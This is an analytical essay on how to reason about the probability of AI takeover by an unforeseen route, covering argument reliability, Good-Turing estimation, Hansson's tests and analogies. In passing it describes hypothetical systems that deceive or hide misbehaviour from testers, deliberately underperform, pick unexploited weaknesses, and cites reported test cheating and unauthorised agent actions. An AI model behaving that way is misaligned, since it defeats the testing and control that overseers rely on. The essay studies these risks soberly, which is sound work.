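**How often arguments fail.** It is hard to say how much to trust an argument of this kind. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common, because not all lead to a retraction. Long arguments are also more likely to contain an error than short ones. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, took around 30 steps to put the probability of one kind of disaster at less than two in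 a billion per year. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times higher than two in a billion.

Feeling certain is not much help either. In another study by Slovic and colleagues, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were right only 90% of the time. These were quick answers to a quiz, and somebody who has spent years on an argument should do better. But participants could have checked their answers against public health statistics, and there are no such statistics on whether AI systems will take over.

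A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety analysis had overlooked a reason to doubt some of the evidence. The Earth's survival was poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because nobody would have been around to notice if it had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. Someone who finds a mistake in a sceptic's argument about AI still has to work out how correcting it changes the conclusion.

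*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example from the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the collider would produce a disastrous black hole. When a figure is that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Sceptics can address this by adding arguments that don't depend on the first one, not just by making their figure even smaller. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety study of black holes for doing so. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate. In case that was wrong, it argued that dangerous ones would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and in case that was wrong too, that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter.

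A sceptic about takeover could try the same approach by arguing that people would refuse to help an AI system, that others would switch it off if some did help, and that it could not survive for long without people. If each argument had a 20% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be only 0.8%. But they aren't very independent, because a system much better at deception than anyone expected might get people to help it, keep them from noticing the danger, and persuade them to go on maintaining its power supply.

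For most probabilities, greater uncertainty could lower the figure as easily as raise it. But when someone claims that the chance is one in a million, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt about the argument pushes the overall probability up. For the same reason, doubt pushes extremely high probabilities down. Someone who is 90% sure of an argument that takeover is 99.9% certain, and who would give takeover at most a 2% chance if the argument were wrong, should put the overall probability at about 90%.

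The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. A sceptic who puts the probability of takeover at 5%, with the same trust in the argument and the same 2% otherwise, ends up at 4.85%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are mostly far from tiny. The formula therefore matters little for most of these people, and it matters most for anyone who says that AI "can't" take over.

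The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Ord and colleagues accept this, and suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take risk estimates at face value. In their example, this would lower the adjusted risk from one in a million to about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times higher than the report's figure of one in a billion.

### Giving "something else" a probability

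Bayesian reasoning has the same difficulty. A Bayesian gives each possible explanation a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that explanation predicted the evidence. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the list of explanations must cover everything. Since nobody can think of every possibility, the list has to end with a catch-all, "something not on the list".

If someone gives the catch-all a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. But a Bayesian who gives it some probability also has to say how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a cold or flu, but leaves a 2% chance of something else. A test then gives a result that would turn up in only 1% of patients with a cold or flu. If it would turn up in 30% of patients with something else, the chance of something else rises from 2% to about 38%. If it would turn up in only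 3% of them, the chance rises to only about 6%. The doctor can look up how often flu produces that result, but nobody can look up the rate for an illness they haven't identified.

Much the same happens when researchers look for routes to takeover and find that the ones they have thought of would not work. Suppose, for simplicity, that at most one route works. Before the search, the researchers give 10% to each of three named routes, 30% to a route that nobody has named, and 40% to there being no route. They then rule out the three named routes. If they learn nothing else, they have to scale the remaining 70% up to 100%, so the chance of an unnamed route rises from 30% to 43%, and the chance of no route rises from 40% to 57%.

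The result therefore gives both the believer and the sceptic some support. An unnamed route has become more probable, but the overall probability of takeover, by any route, has fallen from 60% to 43%.

But researchers usually also learn why the named routes failed. If an obstacle blocked them that would also block half of the unnamed routes, the chance of an unnamed route falls slightly, from 30% to about 27%. If each named route failed for reasons specific to it, the chance rises to nearly 43%.

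The original 30% still needs a basis. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can forecast AI catastrophe reliably enough to guide policy. Past failures of foresight might help, though it isn't obvious which ones to count. But anyone who declines to choose a figure and adds up only the named routes has in effect given the catch-all a probability of zero.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

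For some kinds of event, it is possible to estimate the catch-all from data. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method while they were trying to break the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before, they counted the kinds that had turned up exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

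This works because any observation in the collection can be treated as if it had come last. It would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if no other was of the same kind. The share of observations that are the only one of their kind is therefore a good guide to how often the next one will be new.

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents involving its AI systems and sorted them by kind, and 30 of them are each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is then about 30/200, or 15%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that this chance is zero just because a sample contains no examples of new kinds. Since 30 kinds have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all.

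The estimate is fairly accurate if the conditions are right. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the average squared error is at most about 0.62 divided by the number of observations. With 200 incidents, this means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points at worst. A guarantee is harder to get. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different method for dealing with failures that testers have not yet seen, and compares it with Turing and Good's. For theirs, it gives this upper limit:

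upper limit = estimate + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/t).

Here t is the number of observations and δ is the chance that the true figure is above the limit. With an estimate of 15% and a δ of 5%, the limit is about 51% for 200 observations and about 24% for 3,000. A company using this formula to show that new kinds of failure are rare would therefore need to do a great deal of testing.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the method to study why language models make things up, states it for independent observations from a single unchanging source. Records of AI incidents are unlikely to meet these strict conditions. One faulty update may cause dozens of similar incidents in a week, and people are more likely to report an incident that is embarrassing or strange.

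The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If an engineer treats each of the 200 incidents as the only one of its kind, the estimate is 100%. If the engineer puts them all under "software problem", it is zero. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the estimate is meaningless until the company decides which differences between incidents matter.

Even a good estimate gives only the combined chance of everything new. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains that most earlier results about the method apply to this total and not to any single event within it. The 15% could belong to one fairly common kind of incident that the company has been lucky to avoid, or to thousands of very rare ones. It is also a share of incidents, not the chance that something will happen. If the company has 40 incidents a year, it should expect one of a new kind in the next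 month or two.

The estimate also doesn't measure how serious a new incident would be. An AI system that sends a customer the wrong invoice counts as much as one that shuts down a hospital. So nobody could use the 15% as a probability of takeover, or even as evidence that takeover is among the kinds of incident that have yet to occur. A company might see new kinds of minor mistake every week without any of them being a step towards losing control.

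Changes in capability are a bigger problem. The 200 incidents came from the systems the company was using at the time. If it replaces them with systems that can run for days without supervision and spend money, the next incident will come from a different source than the recorded ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to cover situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably, as well as those it has never encountered. This helps find gaps in existing data, but a record of weaker systems can't contain incidents that only a more capable system could cause.

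The method also assumes that new incidents turn up by chance. A system trying to take over would choose its actions, and it would have good reason to look for weaknesses that had never caused an incident, since people are more likely to have repaired the others. The first weakness it used might therefore be one that would cause a failure by accident only once in a million years.

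## When a mere possibility is a reason to act or to worry

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that an AI system will take over by an unforeseen route. Some people think they don't need one, because the mere possibility of a disaster that size is reason enough to try to avoid it. People who want faster AI development make a similar argument about the diseases AI might cure. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls these mere possibility arguments, because people who make them infer what somebody should do directly from what may happen.

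Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, was writing about nanotechnology. Its critics feared machines that would copy themselves and replace humanity, while its keenest supporters hoped for cheap solar energy and the revival of frozen bodies. He noticed that each side saw how uncertain the other's predictions were and played down the uncertainty of its own. The arguments take two forms:

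- Negative: A can lead to B. B should not happen. So nobody should do A.
- Positive: A can lead to B. B should happen. So somebody should do A.

Such arguments need not be faulty. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it may be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously listen. He loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and it is hard to think of a comparable disaster that would follow from not firing it.

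Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because they may prove toxic after years of use. This warning is much less persuasive, since the devices may also cure people more effectively than existing treatments.

### Hansson's two tests

Mere possibility arguments are too easy to make. Almost any action or inaction could start a conflict that ends in war. Nobody can act on every such possibility, and Hansson describes two mistakes people make in choosing among them. They consider only the possibilities someone has already mentioned, or they pick the ones that suit their existing opinions. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), he adds that a biased selection is especially likely when only one side of a dispute has passionate or well-funded supporters.

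Hansson's test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect that the same action could have. If that effect is no less plausible and matters at least as much, the original argument fails. For example, an army could use insect-sized flying robots to attack, which is a reason not to develop them. But it could also use them to gather intelligence, which might prevent a war if countries that know more about each other are less likely to fight. Hansson leaves the dispute open, since a critic could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could reply that they would make it harder for terrorists to hide.

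"No less plausible" includes cases where nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. If the two effects matter equally, they only cancel out, leaving no argument in either direction. The test also doesn't rebut an argument backed by real evidence. "Cigarettes can kill" is a mere possibility argument, and a smoker can reply that many things can kill. That reply fails once the other person adds that about half of smokers die early from smoking.

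The test of alternative causes is to check whether the same effect could occur without the action. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a growing divide between people with access to it and people without. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could have this effect, including whatever people funded instead. The test also applies to hopes. Nanotechnology may provide a cheap way to remove salt from seawater, but so may biotechnology. Until somebody can outline how one of them would do this, the hope is not a reason to prefer either.

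In 2011, Hansson built the tests into a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Use science to refute some of them and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. The marks of seriousness are novelty, effects with no limit in space or time, and interference with complex systems.
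5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each way things might turn out, and choose a course of action that people could still defend.

It matters that we check the science behind a possible threat before we consider how serious it would be. In 1969 there was a scare about polywater, a supposed form of water that would spread until it had replaced all the water on Earth. Polywater would have met every criterion for a serious threat, but it soon turned out not to exist.

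### Applying the tests to takeover and to lost cures

The claim "Advanced AI may take over by an unforeseen route" contains no recommendation, so we have to add an action before we can apply Hansson's tests. Suppose the argument is that developing more capable AI at the present rate (A) may lead to a takeover by an unforeseen route (B), so developers should slow down.

More capable AI may also prevent a catastrophe in a way nobody has foreseen, perhaps by finding a defence against a pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation. Without further evidence, nobody can show that this is less plausible than a takeover, and it matters about as much. The two possibilities therefore cancel out, and the argument for slowing down fails if it rests only on the possibility of a takeover. Unforeseen cures for ordinary diseases would probably not be enough to cancel out that possibility, because a cure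 that arrives ten years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, while people can never reverse a takeover.

Under the test of alternative causes, the result depends on who slows down. If only one company does, its rivals may build the same systems a few months later and with less care. In that case a takeover is no less plausible, and the test gives the company no reason to slow down. If every developer slows down, a takeover in the near future becomes less plausible, because it would require systems that nobody had built yet.

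Hansson also suggests putting a different technology into the argument to see whether it still works. "Quantum computing may end civilisation by an unforeseen route" has the same form, and few people would worry about it. But an AI system, unlike a quantum computer, can look for ways to achieve something. Thompson's evolved circuit and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests show that automatic searches find solutions that people had not thought of or did not want.

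The argument about takeover still works in this more specific form, but it now depends on evidence about what searches find rather than on mere possibility, and that evidence comes from tasks far easier than taking over. People could also use the same ability to search for defences. The argument is still a good reason for precautions that sacrifice few of AI's benefits, such as testing systems before release and keeping the means to shut them down. It is a weaker reason for a long halt, which would also give up the possible defences.

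Without further support, "Slowing AI may cost cures we cannot foresee" is no stronger an argument. Slowing AI may also lead to unforeseen cures, since some of the money and scientists might go to other medical research. A slowdown could even bring AI's own cures sooner if it prevented an accident that would have led governments to ban AI. People may also lose the cures without any slowdown, for instance if an AI system takes over and does not have the goal of improving human health.

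This argument has a more specific version. Programs such as AlphaFold already help researchers look for drugs, so there is a credible account of how AI could contribute to cures. But people can foresee this benefit, and slowing only the most capable general-purpose systems need not affect those programs.

A takeover would have all the marks of seriousness, because it would be unprecedented, have no limit in space or time, and interfere with whole economies and governments. The loss of cures during a temporary slowdown would have fewer. People have always died of diseases that later generations could cure, and the loss would end soon after the slowdown did, though it would be permanent for anyone who died in the meantime.

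The last step is to imagine judging the decision in hindsight. Suppose that developers slow down and that by 2050 everyone knows AI was never dangerous. People whose relatives died waiting for a cure might still accept a one-year delay that developers had used for safety tests, but they probably wouldn't accept a twenty-year delay that nobody had ever reviewed. If AI had instead taken over after developers skipped some cheap tests, nobody could defend the decision to skip them. The exercise needs no probabilities, but it depends on what people looking back would think reasonable, and a sceptic and a believer may imagine this very differently.

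### Nordmann's objection to speculative ethics

Some philosophers think that ethicists should spend much less time on distant possibilities. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticises a habit he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. People begin with an "if" about a development that may never happen, then drop the "if" and claim that a consequence of the development demands attention now. One can reasonably say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but not that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

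Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so people should not waste it on incredible futures while current developments need attention. He contrasts debates about such futures with the one about global warming, where people first made sure the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and where the danger did not depend on a scientific breakthrough.

Arguments about takeover can make the slide Nordmann describes, for example by beginning with "if AI systems become far more capable than people" and ending with "we have only a few years left". Extrapolation makes the slide easier. Nordmann's example is a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, and the workshop's minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress it might match natural speech by 2020. The forecast was too optimistic,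 but less absurd than it might have seemed in 2007. By 2023, brain implants had let people with paralysis communicate at between 60 and 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of ordinary conversation.

Nordmann is less fair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of treating two possibilities as equally probable because neither is certain. But Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, and a possibility can be worth considering even if it is much less probable than the alternative. Some of Nordmann's "ifs" have also become less hypothetical. One of his examples was a proposal to change criminal law so that courts could hold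 machines responsible for their actions. Companies have since disclosed that their AI agents acted on real computer systems without authorisation, so the question of who should be responsible is now a practical one.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would go without ethical guidance. She thought they should put their effort where it does the most good, whether or not the subject is speculative. She also argued that some very unlikely events are bad enough to be worth preparing for. Hansson quotes her example, the extremely slim chance that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth.

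Hansson answers that particles with at least as much energy constantly strike the Earth from space, which is a major reason for setting that fear aside. Both seem to be right. The possibility deserved some attention, but not much, because physicists had relevant evidence. Nature provides no similar evidence about AI takeover, so it is harder to know when to stop thinking about it.

Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. He calls it explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, and this philosophy also studies what people mean by their visions of the future. On this view, a story about an unforeseen takeover might reveal what people assume about control, but it could not justify a law. Urueña (2022) objects that Nordmann overlooks the large differences between ways of anticipating the future. For example,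 an emergency planner can prepare for a flood without predicting one.

### Whether anything could count against takeover arguments

In 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen complained that people who warn of an AI catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and do not explain what would prove them wrong. He has a point about the claim that a route to takeover exists, because no number of failed searches could refute it. But the same is true of the claim that there is life on another planet. Failed searches can still make either claim less probable, and that is usually enough of a test.

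In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the premises on which arguments about AI risk first conflict. They used language models to break down what guests said in 463 transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast into separate premises. On existential risk, they compared each of 26 optimistic arguments with each of 43 pessimistic ones. Among the pairs that disagreed, the earliest conflict was over a claim about causes in about 37%, a forecast in about 27%, and moral values in only about 1%. The language models also filled in premises that the speakers had left unstated, so these figures partly reflect the models' interpretations.

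Truong and colleagues then considered how far evidence could settle disputes about causes. They thought experiments or simulations could directly address a few, such as those about the effects of regulation, and that research could narrow others, including whether safeguards will work. But they doubted that evidence would do much to settle whether the danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself. So it is too crude to call the whole case unfalsifiable.

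Truong and colleagues reconstruct Roman Yampolskiy's argument with premises that include the claims that current AI systems already behave in unintended ways and that no test can guarantee that a system isn't deceiving people. Someone who accepts both might treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger but refuse to treat good behaviour as evidence of safety. This is inconsistent with probability theory. The probability that a system is dangerous before a test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if catching the system misbehaving would raise the probability, not catching it must lower the probability.

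Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and that testers would catch 60% of dangerous systems misbehaving and 30% of safe ones. If they catch this system misbehaving, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 33%. If they don't, it falls to 12.5%. Now suppose that dangerous systems hide their behaviour so well that testers catch only 30% of them, the same share as safe ones. Then the chance of danger stays at 20% whether the result is clean or bad. People who dismiss clean results because systems may be hiding something have to take bad results less seriously as well.

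Optimists can protect their views in the same way. One of Yann LeCun's premises is that society will improve its safeguards as AI becomes more capable, as engineers did with jet engines. This premise becomes impossible to test if people treat every accident as a useful lesson and every year without one as proof that the safeguards work.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, proposes ranking risks by the evidence for them. Level 1 contains observable risks, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of power in a few companies. Level 2 contains speculative ones, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals. He argues that governments should focus on Level 1. He writes that in the sixty years since I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could keep improving itself, nobody has observed this or the other things that takeover stories require. He concludes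 that people should think catastrophe less likely.

The lack of any sign of takeover in those sixty years should lower estimates of the danger, but only slightly. For most of that time, no AI system was capable enough, so people who expected a takeover and people who didn't would both have predicted that nothing would happen. Suppose someone gave the danger a 30% chance of being real, and thought that even if it was, there was a 90% chance of seeing no sign of it by 2025. Seeing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 28%. If they had instead thought a real danger had an 80% chance of producing clear signs by then, their estimate should fall to about 8%. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, before companies disclosed unauthorised actions by their AI agents. Those incidents were nowhere near a takeover, but they make it harder to treat unwanted behaviour by AI agents as purely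 hypothetical.

The line between the levels is not very clear either. One of the Level 1 entries is that more than 300 million jobs are at risk, which is a forecast. Any unprecedented disaster would be on Level 2 until it happened, so the ranking reflects how much people know about a risk rather than how much it matters. The ranking would be most useful for choosing between measures that each help with only one level, and less useful for judging measures such as testing AI systems before release, which could help with both.

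The argument that more capable systems will find unforeseen routes does make predictions about events far short of takeover. More capable models should find more unintended solutions, and more of these should be missing from the lists that testers draw up beforehand. When people let AI models attack practice versions of computer networks or safety procedures, each generation should win more often and surprise the defenders more. Several observations would count against the argument:

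- Over several generations, more capable models win such exercises no more often, or win only by methods the defenders had listed.
- Models become more persuasive only by writing more, and gain nothing when people limit the length of their messages.
- Models find new ways into important systems but no new ways to stay there after people notice.
- In realistic drills, staff take back control as quickly from new models as they did from old ones.

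None of these would be decisive, and testers would have to check that the models weren't deliberately doing badly. But together they would be good reason to think that greater capability helps much less with taking over than the argument assumes, while the opposite results should worry sceptics.

### Who has to prove what

Andone and Lomelí Hernández (2022) point out that policy-makers often justify decisions under uncertainty with arguments from ignorance. Both sides of the takeover dispute can do the same, by treating the lack of proof that AI is dangerous as proof that it is safe, or the reverse. Nordmann complains that enthusiasts for human enhancement similarly shift the burden of proof onto people who refuse to prepare for a speculative future.

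It helps to separate what people should believe from what they should do. Someone can buy a smoke alarm without believing that the house will burn down. In a simple model, a precaution is worth its cost if

p > c / (rL),

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, c the cost of the precaution and r the share of the expected loss it removes. If an alarm costs £20 and halves the expected loss from a fire that would do £300,000 of damage, it is worth buying if the chance of such a fire is above about one in 7,500. Nobody has to prove that there will be a fire, but the buyer does need some reason to think that the chance is that high.

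Less evidence of a danger is needed to justify acting when the stakes are higher or when people couldn't recover any of the loss later. It also matters whether people can reverse the precaution. In July 1974, researchers voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they resumed them with safeguards after a conference the following February. Precautions can also stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. In the early 1980s, many countries banned men who have sex with men from giving blood for life, to avoid spreading HIV. As Hansson reports, better blood tests later made lifelong bans unnecessary, but many countries still had them in 2020. A slowdown of AI would be easier to justify if its supporters said in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

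The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This lowers the standard of proof, but there still has to be a threat. Some versions of the principle count only credible threats. Roache objected that this could exclude a disaster that is unlikely but bad enough to count in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

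Hansson's discussion of the MMR vaccine shows what a minimum of plausibility might involve. Researchers looked for higher rates of autism among vaccinated people and found none, and nobody has offered a plausible mechanism. It remains possible that the vaccine causes autism, but only in the sense that skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream may cause it. It is just as possible that the vaccine prevents autism, and none of these possibilities is worth acting on.

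The case for worrying about takeover by an unforeseen route is stronger, even though nobody can compare rates or name the route. AI systems can search for means themselves, which is a specific reason to single them out, and there is some evidence of what such searches find. That seems enough to justify precautions that impose little burden or are easy to reverse. A burdensome and lasting precaution would need better evidence, especially about how a system could stop people from taking back control.

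### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, it seems that anyone can extort money by making a big enough threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Suppose a stranger demands five pounds and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill a million people. If there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss is a millionth of a life, and most people would keep the money. He then raises the number to a trillion trillion. Unless his story becomes less believable as fast as the number grows, the expected loss becomes enormous and people seem to have reason to pay.

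One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to say how small they must be. The chance of dying in a car on a short trip is probably less than one in a million, and someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt. Another response is that a threat becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows. This is plausible for strangers who claim magic powers but harder to justify as a general rule. Hansson's test of alternative effects also works well here. Paying the stranger may cause an equally large disaster, perhaps because another magician punishes people who give in to threats. Nobody has any reason to think this less likely than the stranger's story, so the two possibilities cancel out.

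Most warnings about AI takeover are not muggings of this kind, because the people who give them do not think the probability is tiny. The objection does apply to anyone who concedes that the chance is negligible and then multiplies it by trillions of future people.

The threshold can be fairly high when only people alive today are counted. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that cures from AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that delaying AI by a year would lead to six million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of a takeover that killed everyone by more than about 0.075 percentage points. A sceptic who puts that chance at one in a million should reject the delay. Someone who puts it at 5% should accept the delay if it would remove more than 1.5% of the risk, which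 would depend largely on what developers did with the year.

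## What makes an argument from analogy strong or weak

No AI system has ever taken over, so anyone estimating the chance that one will has to reason partly from other cases. People have compared AI systems with chimpanzees, toasters, corporations and Spanish conquistadors. These comparisons lead to very different conclusions, and some are much better evidence than others.

In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing drugs chemically similar to morphine, hoping that they would prevent spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might relieve pain too, and tests on animals and then on people showed that he was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes his guess among its examples of an argument with this form:

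1. The source is like the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. So the target has that feature too, or a similar one.

Here morphine is the source and meperidine the target. The shared features are the chemical structure and the curled tails, and the inferred feature is pain relief. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, since many drugs that resemble each other in some ways have different effects.

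The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known likenesses between the source and the target the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. Features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target make up the neutral analogy. The neutral analogy is very large when the target is an AI system that nobody has built yet.

An analogy's strength depends on which likenesses are relevant to the conclusion, so people can't measure it just by counting likenesses and subtracting differences. John Stuart Mill came close to the counting view. He thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion, unless we know that it is irrelevant. But it is hard to decide what is irrelevant. For example, being the same colour as another swan has the same logical properties as being the same length as another line. Swans of the same colour often gather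 in groups, but the shared logical properties give us no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

Greater likeness can even make an argument from analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it was less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

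### Hesse, Bartha and Norton

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good analogy in science:

1. The source and the target share some observable features.
2. In the source, the shared features have a causal connection with the inferred one.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

The causal requirement excludes the swan argument, because whatever makes swans gather has nothing to do with the logic of "same colour as", so there is no connection to transfer to lines. But it also excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metal. Pointed objects attracted the electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He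 was right, though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points.

A causal connection isn't enough to make an analogy reliable. Norton's *Analogy* (2011) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who knew that sound waves travel through air and water waves through water. They inferred that light waves must also have a medium, which they called the ether. Sound and water waves do depend on their media, but light turned out not to need one.

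In Paul Bartha's 2010 model, someone who offers an analogy must first state how the shared features are connected to the inferred one in the source. The connection may be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would block it. A difference is critical only if the stated connection depends on a feature that the target lacks.

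Three British court cases show that the strength of an analogy depends on relevant similarities more than on overall resemblance. In 1932, after a woman became ill from drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, the House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care to a consumer who had no chance to examine the product beforehand. In 1941 another court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair had caused a lift to collapse. A crane is much more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer, but the principle did not protect a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about its defects.

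Norton doubts that any set of general conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks facts about the subject justify each inference, and these facts differ every time. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before it reaches the plains, so he concluded that the moon had mountains, and he calculated that the highest rose about four miles. According to Norton, the inference worked because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way in both places. The Earth was just a convenient example, and Galileo could instead have used a head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

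Norton also describes an analogy that engineers use for gas flowing through a tube. The gas loses momentum through friction with the walls, and it loses heat to them if they are cooler. If both losses happen by the same mechanism, then

f/8 = St,

where f measures the friction and St the rate at which heat passes to the walls. The friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to work out the heat. They did not decide whether to trust this analogy by weighing likenesses against differences. They measured both quantities and found that the equation holds roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

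Norton complains that Bartha's model has become very elaborate and still relies on intuition at crucial points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Norton's own view gives little guidance when nobody knows the underlying facts, which is when people most need an analogy. AI takeover is plainly such a case. Bartha's conditions seem more useful for working out which facts to look for, but Norton is probably right that the analogy adds little once people know those facts.

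These theories also differ on how much an analogy can establish. On Mill's view, it can raise the probability of a conclusion. Hesse has no theory of degrees of strength, so her requirements are better suited to deciding whether an idea deserves further investigation. Bartha's model allows for both. For Norton, an analogy is as strong as the fact behind it, and in Galileo's case that fact was very strong.

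The strength of an argument from analogy also depends on how much we know about the things being compared. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, found this suggestive, since Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable". Mill had been less impressed, because people knew so little about the properties of planets that might affect life. People could react in either way to the claim that AI systems "might" do to humanity what humans did to some other species.

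### What people use analogies for

An analogy that is no good as evidence may still be excellent for explaining an idea. The crime boss who runs his empire from prison helps explain how words alone can have physical effects, and it doesn't matter for that purpose that an AI system has no loyal followers. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish helps explain how somebody can predict a winner without predicting the moves.

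People use other analogies mainly to illustrate a view. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superintelligent machines to serve us is a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. The comparison conveys his unease well, but it gives anyone who already disagrees with him about AI no reason to change their mind.

An analogy can also refute a claim that something is impossible. A sparrow refutes "Nothing heavier than air can fly", though it doesn't show how to build an aeroplane. A case can also be used as part of a reference class to estimate a probability. A single striking example is not enough for this, because the estimate depends on all the similar cases, including the unremarkable ones.

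People run into trouble when they introduce an analogy for one of these purposes and then rely on it for another. Someone may say that raising an AI system could be like raising a chimpanzee, just to show that a friendly manner can be deceptive. The discussion may then turn to what a chimpanzee would do, as if that were evidence of what the AI system would do.

Choosing an example selectively can weaken an analogy. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has repeated a comparison between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young but could tear its owner's face off as an adult. People also raise golden retrievers from infancy, and those dogs almost never maul their owners. If the only reason to mention the chimpanzee is that it is more frightening, the comparison adds nothing to the case for worry.

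The same problem affects a well-known comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but people now use contraception, so perhaps an AI system that developers train towards one goal will end up pursuing another. One could just as well compare training with how a child learns, and children often do come to share the values their parents teach them. People also often use the evolutionary comparison to show that a system may behave well in training and badly in a new setting. It supports that claim poorly, because each generation learns from its own surroundings, so modern people were not raised in an ancestral setting and then moved to a new one.

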